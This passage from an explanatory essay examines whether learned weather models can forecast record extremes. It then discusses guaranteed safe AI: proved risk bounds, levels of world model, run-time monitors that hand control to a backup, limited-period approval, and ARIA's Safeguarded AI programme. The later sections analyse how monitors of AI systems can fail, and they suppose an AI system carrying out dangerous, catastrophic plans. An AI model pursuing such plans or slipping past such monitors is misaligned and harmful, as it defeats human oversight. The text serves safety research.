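The training data still included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. Such storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat of condensing water. The networks did much better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They then correctly predicted that every tested storm in that basin would strengthen, and many forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13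 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but not what it had learned from weak cyclones to strong ones, or from one kind of storm to another. The study covers only one fairly old model, which the researchers chose partly because training it 25 times took little compute. They expect the same weakness in other models that learn the same way, but they haven't tested this.

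### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the Dubai area, averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square. The highest value for that area in the training data of three learned models was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and that GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, although its one-day forecast reached 44 mm.

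The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from similar storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The training data included many storms of the same type at similar latitudes with as much rain or more. To test for translocation, the researchers trained GraphCast a little further on altered data, in which the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area never exceeded 30 mm in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. Its forecast of the wind and pressure pattern was still correct, and its global scores hardly changed.

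This is good evidence that data from elsewhere shaped the Dubai forecast, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data still included the strong storms, with falsely low rainfall. This could have taught the network that such storms never produce more than 30 mm, rather than leaving it with no information about them. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing the strong storms.

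GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. The five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 each brought 90 mm or more in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for them peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though the training data included a storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to blurring, since neural networks tend to learn large-scale patterns better than small ones. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme event even when it doesn't need to extrapolate.

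### A year of broken records

A test on a single storm can make a model look unusually good or bad. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines all the local records set over land, outside Antarctica, in 2020. It counts a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records were about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked, so they had little effect on average scores. They are also far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

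The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole year, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the shortest forecasts. The result was the same for 2018.

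The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it only mildly underestimated heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models have a "soft cap" near the most extreme local value in their training data.

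Straight-line growth doesn't by itself prove that there is a cap. Many learned models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both normally distributed, and that the predictable part accounts for 90% of the variance. The ideal average forecast is then the predictable part. On days that turn out y degrees above normal, this part averages 0.9y, so the ideal forecast is too low by

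y − 0.9y = 0.1y.

A model with no cap can still fall short by 1 degree on days that are 10 degrees above normal and by 1.5 degrees on days that are 15 degrees above. If a strict cap held the forecast at the old record, each degree above that record would add a full degree to the error. The slope of the line relating error to temperature is therefore better evidence of a cap than its straightness.

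### Misses and false alarms

Comparing models only on the records that occurred also creates the forecaster's dilemma described earlier, because it doesn't penalise a model for predicting records that don't happen. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and added other tests. In one, they varied the threshold for predicting a record, and HRES still had a better trade-off between misses and false alarms.

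Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022. They included Aurora, another learned model, and checked every model against the same weather data. The table gives their results for heat records.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Records predicted per record observed |
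|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed fewer heat records, but it predicted about 50% more than occurred. It generally had the lowest squared error on observed records, but at longer lead times it did considerably worse than every learned model on a weighted score that also counts false alarms. This score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. That makes it a poor match for flood warnings, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

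Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that after statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the method fits its correction to the same outcomes it then uses to score the forecasts, so the result describes what the forecasts could achieve with an ideal correction, which nobody can fit to a record before it happens.

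### Forecasting a range of outcomes

An ensemble produces dozens of possible outcomes, from which forecasters can calculate probabilities, so they don't have to choose between one plausible outcome and the average of many. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. The comparison also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

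| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed per record expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | Baseline | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles scored better than ECMWF's in every region and at every lead time from 12 hours to five days, though sometimes by only 1–2%, as with WeatherGen's record forecasts in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. They also predicted the number of records almost correctly, which is strong evidence against a hard cap on their heat forecasts. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, so many of the original ensemble's misses came from a spread that was too narrow or a bias detectable from past errors.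 But the correction made it predict too many records, and it still scored worse than the learned ensembles.

Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared different kinds of forecast. Learned models trained on squared error forecast an average, which is less extreme, whereas HRES predicts one possible course of the weather. This difference helps explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the 90% example, a random draw from the correct range of outcomes would fall short by the same 0.1y on average, and its random variation would add to its squared error. Its squared error would therefore be larger than that of the ideal average forecast, even on record days.

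HRES must have had some other advantage. For heat records, part of the explanation is that it predicted too many. For cold and wind records it predicted about the right number, yet it usually still had the smallest error on those that occurred. HRES starts from the best available estimate of current conditions, so it may follow the real weather more closely than a random draw from the likely outcomes would. The data used to check the forecasts came from ECMWF's own system, which may also have favoured HRES. A soft cap in the older learned models is still plausible too, and would fit the large gap in the shortest forecasts, where the average and any single likely outcome should be close together.

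The choice of data matters more for records than for ordinary weather. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the learned ensembles at some lead times. The learned ensembles again did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 improving the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead.

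The opposing headlines can therefore both be right. HRES gave better single forecasts of heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020, while newer learned ensembles gave better probabilities of heat records in 2022. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, and they say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Temperature varies smoothly across space and time, so good forecasts of record heat may not carry over to record wind or rain.

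### Tropical cyclones again

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so for 78%. Both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data on average.

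These results don't contradict the experiment with deleted storms. In that experiment, FourCastNet also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well without any in its training data, and failed only to predict their strength. Most of the 178 storms had precedents, since the study included every available storm that reached hurricane strength. The position scores cover only real storms, and only the forecasts in which a tracking program could find them, so they don't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

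More relevant training data may improve intensity forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later.

A storm can also be unusual without being strong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, divided 104 typhoons by the shape of their paths. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model for ordinary paths, but 9.4% larger for the 14 typhoons that turned suddenly. Rarity alone doesn't explain the larger errors, because Pangu-Weather's errors were 33% smaller than the ECMWF model's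 for the seven typhoons that looped. The differences for sudden-turning and looping typhoons are uncertain because both groups are small.

### Manufacturing extremes

If the record contains too few extremes, researchers can simulate more with a model. One method, rare-event sampling, uses most of the computing time on simulations that are heading towards the event.

Suppose an event requires three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Ordinary simulation would produce it about once in 1,000 runs. Researchers could instead start 400 runs, keep the 40 or so that pass the first step, and make ten slightly different copies of each. After doing the same at the second step, they would again have about 400 runs, and about 40 of these would reach the event. Each run now counts as only a hundredth of an ordinary one, so the estimated probability is still

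(40/400) × (1/100) = 1 in 1,000,

but the researchers have 40 examples to study.

Real weather has no such clear steps, so the algorithm needs another way to identify promising runs. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to forecast which runs of PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, were likely to lead to a heatwave in France or the American Midwest. PlaSim simulated the weather itself. With 400 runs, the method matched the results of 50,000 ordinary runs for heatwaves with return periods of up to 50,000 years. Ordinary simulation with 400 runs was accurate only for return periods of up to about 50 years.

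In the same comparison, a common version of rare-event sampling, which scores each run by its current temperature, stopped finding hotter events beyond a return period of about 100 years. This wrongly suggested an upper limit on temperature. When the learned model simulated the weather on its own, it gave wrong return periods even for events expected once every few decades. It was still accurate enough for choosing which runs to copy, because the weights correct for those choices.

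The weights can't correct errors in PlaSim itself. If PlaSim makes severe heatwaves ten times too rare, an accurate sampling method will reproduce that error. Lancelin and colleagues say that their work doesn't address how well PlaSim's rare events represent the real world. Larger ensembles have the same limit. If a model gives an outcome a 1 in 1,000 probability, that outcome has a 5% chance of appearing in 50 forecasts and a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000, the largest ensemble WeatherNext Cyclones can produce. But the outcome's real probability may differ from the model's.

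Another approach is to search for an extreme directly. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, asked whether Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, could have turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a learned component, and adjusted the starting conditions over 1,000 rounds to minimise

(forecast − target)² + α × (average squared change in starting conditions),

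plus a penalty for sudden jumps at the start. The target was an extremely strong storm near the place where Sandy came ashore. A larger α keeps the starting conditions closer to the real ones.

The search produced a storm that turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Making α five times larger gave about 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gave 896 hPa, so the severity depends partly on a setting the researchers chose. They also made 1,000 random changes of a similar size to the starting conditions, and none of the resulting storms came close. Hakim and Agrawal say the method doesn't show how likely such a storm is.

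A search for the worst storm, like a planner choosing actions, may find errors in the model. The version of NeuralGCM used for the search was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. A comparison with weather balloon readings was reassuring. The altered forecast needed a mass of cold air at about −22°C high above the eastern United States, and the coldest readings there for that time of year were between −20°C and −23°C. This suggests that the cold air was near the limit of what has occurred, but it doesn't establish how often such cold air coincides with a hurricane.

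These methods are useful for planning emergency responses and finding weaknesses in a design. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data of learned models. This could fill gaps like the one behind FourCastNet's failure, but the model would also learn any errors in the simulated storms.

### When a record is a new regime

Many of the heat records in these studies were new only for a particular place and month. A record temperature for March may be normal in April, or in March a few hundred kilometres away. Dubai's rain was unprecedented locally, but its wind and humidity were not, and their combination, though new to Dubai, was familiar elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, warns that the label "record-breaking" can hide this difference. Some models had also trained on data from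 after the 2017 cut-off for records.

A learned model can therefore succeed on a record-breaking event when its training data include strong events of the same kind from other places. The model failed most clearly when the researchers removed those events from all regions of the training data. Forecasters could not have told which of these cases they faced from the size of the record or the model's average score. They also needed to know from meteorology which storms work in the same way.

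The engineers at the flood barrier could use the same reasoning. Their record has no overflow, but reservoirs on other rivers may have overflowed. Data from those rivers could help if the spillways, channels and gates work similarly.

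## What the proof inherits, and what run-time monitoring adds

Suppose the engineers have built the best world model they can from hydraulics, tests on the steel and records of overflows on other rivers, and a verifier has proved a bound on the yearly probability of an overload. The model may still be wrong, and the proof does not reduce that risk. Monitoring the barrier in operation can reduce it, but only for some kinds of error.

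### Adding the model's error to the bound

Let B be the proved bound, and let F be the event that the world departs from the model in a way that matters for the specification. Harm while the model holds has a probability of at most B, and any other harm requires F, so

P(harm) ≤ B + P(F).

This is Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument, with the pessimistic assumption that a failed model always leads to harm. If B is 1 in 1,050, the barrier meets its limit of 1 in 500 only if P(F) is below about 1 in 950. Even if the verifier proved that the model never allows an overload, P(F) would still have to be below 1 in 500.

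Dalrymple and colleagues give a version for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The table uses an ε of one in a million.

| Steps | Duration at one step per second | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 99.9% |
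| 100,000 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 116 days | 0.005% |

An assurance of 37% doesn't mean a 63% chance of harm, because many errors in a model are harmless. The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose the model is wrong only when the reservoir overflows, which happens for one day every 100 years. The model is therefore wrong in about 1 hour out of 36,500. Using that error rate as ε for a year of hourly steps gives an assurance of 79%, although the chance of an overflow that year is only 1%.

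### Where the per-step figure could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues assume that "we have reason to believe" the figure for ε, but recorded data can't provide that reason. By the rule of three, showing that P(F) is below 1 in 950 a year would take about 2,850 years without a model failure. Dividing the time into shorter steps doesn't help, because ε must then be smaller for each step. The record would also have to cover the conditions of use, including any that a planner creates by exploiting the model's errors.

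A model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If it puts the probability of an overload in the next hour at 1 in a million and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the hour will still almost certainly pass without one. Errors are easier to see in a model that sets firm limits, as a sound overapproximation does. If the model allows the river to contribute between 60 and 90 tonnes to the load, an accurate reading of 95 proves it wrong.

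The figure would therefore have to come from physical arguments, tests of components, or the track record of similar models. A track record includes errors from causes that nobody listed, but it can't support very small figures. If 1,000 comparable models had all held up, the 95% upper limit on the share that fail would still be about 3 in 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. The engineers did this when they averaged two models of an overflow. But someone has to choose the weights, and a cause nobody has thought of gets no weight.

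### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5, and the kind of evidence that could support a model in an unobserved regime differs by level.

| Level | World model | Evidence that could cover an unobserved regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests on other regimes withheld from training |
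| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have proposed | Whatever supports the human-made models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Separate measurements of each mechanism |
| 4 | Abstractions proved sound relative to the laws of physics | Experiments supporting those laws, and measurements of the particular system |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed |

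If a Level 1 simulator passed a test like the one with deleted cyclones, that would show that it could extrapolate across that particular gap in its data. At Level 2, developers check whether the learned distribution gives enough weight to specific models, such as those in the scientific literature. This check could reveal that the distribution gave too little weight to the possibility of an overflow, but not that it omitted a cause unknown to science. A Level 3 audit can also miss a cause, as the designers of the radar at Thule did.

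The evidence is much stronger at Level 4, because physicists have tested the basic laws in far more regimes than engineers could test a barrier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains. But nobody can deduce from those laws whether the steel has a crack or debris has blocked the channel. Level 5 avoids these questions, but it works only for specifications that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a rule that the controller never issues a certain command.

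Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a language model could write world models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of people. The weakest relevant part then dominates P(F). If the yearly chance of an important error is 1 in a billion for the physics, 1 in 100,000 for the hydraulics and 1 in 100 for the operators' behaviour, the total can be about 1 in 100, and a better physics model would hardly change it.

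### Watching for mismatches

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a running AI system for signs that the world model is wrong. A monitor compares incoming observations with the model's predictions. If they don't match, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. For a moving car, this means stopping somewhere safe, since switching off the controller would be dangerous. The backup has its own, more limited specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together.

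Monitoring works well for gradual drift. Suppose the model's hourly forecasts of the river level have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and silt then raises the river by 5 cm. A single reading provides almost no evidence of the change, but a monitor can add up the evidence for a 5 cm rise, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. After the rise, each reading adds 0.125 nats on average. An alarm threshold of 11.4 nats limits false alarms to at most about one every ten years, and the monitor detects the silt in about four days. These figures assume that the errors are independent from hour to hour. If errors persist from one hour to the next, false alarms will be more frequent.

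Let d be the chance that the monitor detects a model failure in time, and s the chance that the backup then prevents harm. Leaving aside any harm from false alarms, the bound becomes

P(harm) ≤ B + P(F)(1 − ds).

If P(F) is 1 in 100 a year, d is 95% and s is 99%, the barrier's total risk is at most about 1 in 650, which meets the limit. If d is only 90%, the bound is about 1 in 490, which slightly exceeds it.

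The main advantage of monitoring is that d is much easier to test than P(F). Engineers can simulate model failures instead of waiting thousands of years for real ones. If the monitor detects 59 out of 59 simulated failures, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of failures of that kind. But the result applies to real failures only if they resemble the simulated ones, and the tests won't include failures that nobody has imagined.

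False alarms are also a problem. If the model fails once a century and the monitor gives one false alarm a year, about 99% of alarms are false. Operators may start to ignore the alarms, and each unnecessary switch to the backup can be dangerous, for example when it makes a car stop suddenly in traffic.

### Approving the system for an hour at a time

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or enter a safe mode. A system is easier to verify over a short period, and each new proof can start from fresh measurements.

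Renewing the approval doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. With an ε of one in a million per second, the assurance is 99.6% for each hour but only 37% over 278 consecutive hours. A time limit helps if the check between periods catches errors, or if shorter forecasts are accurate enough to make ε smaller.

The system also needs enough time to reach safety. If the gates take an hour to close, the backup must take over at least an hour before the surge arrives. The engineers have to predict when the surge will arrive, and if they use the same faulty model of the river, the backup may take over too late.

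### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can't prevent harm that is itself the first sign of an error. In the example with two tails, gaining 3 nats of evidence for the heavier tail takes about six loads past the threshold, or some 6,000 trials. If the heavier tail is true, a load large enough to destroy the barrier has a 15% chance of arriving during those trials. Requiring more evidence would reduce false alarms but make the wait longer.

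It often helps to monitor the conditions the model assumes as well as the outcomes it predicts. The space shuttle Challenger's crew couldn't shut down its booster rockets once they had ignited, so a sensor for leaking gas would have been little use. A check before launch could have flagged that the temperature, 31°F, was 22 degrees colder than at any earlier launch with data. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want monitors that check whether the assumed operating conditions still hold and act before a problem develops.

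Some harm is irreversible. Once someone has released a pathogen made with a DNA synthesis machine, an alarm about unexpected infections can't undo the release. In other cases there is no safe state to switch to. Shutting down a power grid cuts off hospitals, and an aircraft can't simply stop in mid-air.

A monitor can also miss a change because it measures the wrong variable. In Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment, an alarm based on disagreement between networks went off less often on a slippery floor than on a normal one. A monitor that compared the predictions with what happened next would probably have done better, since the prediction errors had grown. But it could have reacted only after the block had started to slide, which would be soon enough for a block on a table but might be too late for a car on ice.

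### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't provide strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. At best, in Dickson's view, they can provide guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of its landing software, but the proof didn't address non-software failures, which account for about 80% of the failure risk of a Mars mission, according to one analysis.

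Dickson raises two further practical problems. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and these are far out of reach for a model of human biology. The owner of a DNA synthesis machine would also have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden defects or backdoors.

This critique is convincing for open-ended settings and for specifications that require almost perfect safety. Dickson notes that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high for a machine that malicious people might use. The critique is less convincing for the barrier, where a bound of 1 in 500 would be useful and the engineers don't need to know the position of every drop of water. A model that only puts an upper bound of 90 tonnes on the river's contribution can be right without exact starting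 conditions.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help with modelling soon enough. AI has made proofs easier to produce. Ammann notes that verifying 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system kernel once took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites, language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and none of the tasks required a model of the physical world, so these results don't settle Dickson's point.

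### Explicit assumptions and controlled conditions

One reply to critics is that a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either. This seems right, and a stated upper limit of 90 tonnes is much easier to challenge than an assumption hidden in a neural network's training data, but a written model contains only the assumptions its builders recognised.

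The same reply also favours specifications that need as little modelling as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with simple ones, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain listed pathogens. Proving the second claim doesn't require a simulation of the human body, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

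Another reply is that engineers can design a system to stay within conditions they understand. The barrier's engineers could build a relief channel that keeps the river's contribution below 90 tonnes even when the reservoir overflows. They would then need to show by testing that the channel works, but would not need to predict every possible overflow. Similarly, engineers can design a self-driving car not to operate in snow.

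Practical evidence for this approach comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood intense attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. But designed systems have physical properties that a model may leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. They propose extending proofs down to the physical level, which would remove some assumptions about hardware but add others about materials and manufacturing.

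### If an AI can plan, can we model the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious reply is that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The argument is partly convincing, because an AI system that could reliably carry out a long plan without feedback would need a good model of everything the plan depends on. If people could extract that model, or use the system to help build one, they might get a far better model than engineers have now.

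But a planner with feedback can succeed with a mediocre model. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and the planner's model is right about each step 90% of the time. Without feedback, the chance that every step works is about 1 in 38,000. If the planner can notice a failed step and try again, with up to three independent attempts per step, the chance rises to about 90% with the same model. A safety proof can't rely on retries if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

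A planner also needs a less reliable model than a proof does. A system with a 50% chance of carrying out a catastrophic plan would be extremely dangerous, but a model that predicted correctly half the time would be useless for proving a bound of 1 in 500. The planner also needs an accurate model only of the route it takes, not of every possible route.

Finally, a planner's model may exist only as patterns of activity inside a neural network. Researchers found an accurate street map inside one network trained on taxi rides, but finding it took separate work, and the network still made mistakes in situations that its training data rarely covered. Dangerous planning ability is therefore evidence that a system can predict much of what its plans depend on, but not that people can obtain a model that reliably bounds the probability of rare accidents.

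### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. It first focused on physical systems, with planned applications including energy networks and clinical trials. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, announced a broader toolkit that would also cover software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing these areas. The first was that AI was likely to change society sooner than expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. The second was that people will need better tools to oversee AI systems as they take on longer research tasks.

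Ammann, the current director, launched a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026. The call describes purely digital attacks, which are carried out only by sending data to a system, as a bounded problem that people can in principle fully characterise. This is plausible because, for such attacks, the world model mainly describes code and hardware that people designed. But the call excludes social engineering, configuration mistakes, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Ammann cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the risk may lie outside the proof, as with the Mars rover.

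Ammann also accepts that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions about trusted components may fail in use. The programme will therefore pay a separate team to attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, developers get six weeks to build and verify a component, the attackers get one week to break it, and the last week is for review.

This is a sensible way to look for errors that the proofs can't reveal, but it won't produce enough data to show that such errors are rare. If six teams each completed eight cycles without a successful attack, the rule of three would still allow a chance of up to about 6% that the next attack would succeed. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and Ammann's programme reviews further developer proposals every quarter.

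Work on world models continues alongside the cybersecurity projects. In August 2026 Ammann's programme listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them active. Their shared task is to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the planned result is a single definition about as long as a dissertation. With such a language, an engineer could state that a river contributes between 60 and 90 tonnes without saying which values are more likely, but would still need evidence for the upper limit of 90.

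One team has modelled a physical domain, the supply chains for medicines. Ammann's programme reports that the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and is now working with industrial partners to test its tools. Interviews are a good way to learn about causes missing from a company's data, including past disruptions, but they are less informative about disruptions that nobody in the industry has experienced.

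The programme's tools are also meant to include run-time monitoring, as an extra layer of defence. For scientific models, such as climate and epidemic models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. That is more achievable and would catch many mistakes. It wouldn't settle the question about the barrier, because the model in which an overflow almost never overloads the barrier is consistent, and so is the one in which it always does.
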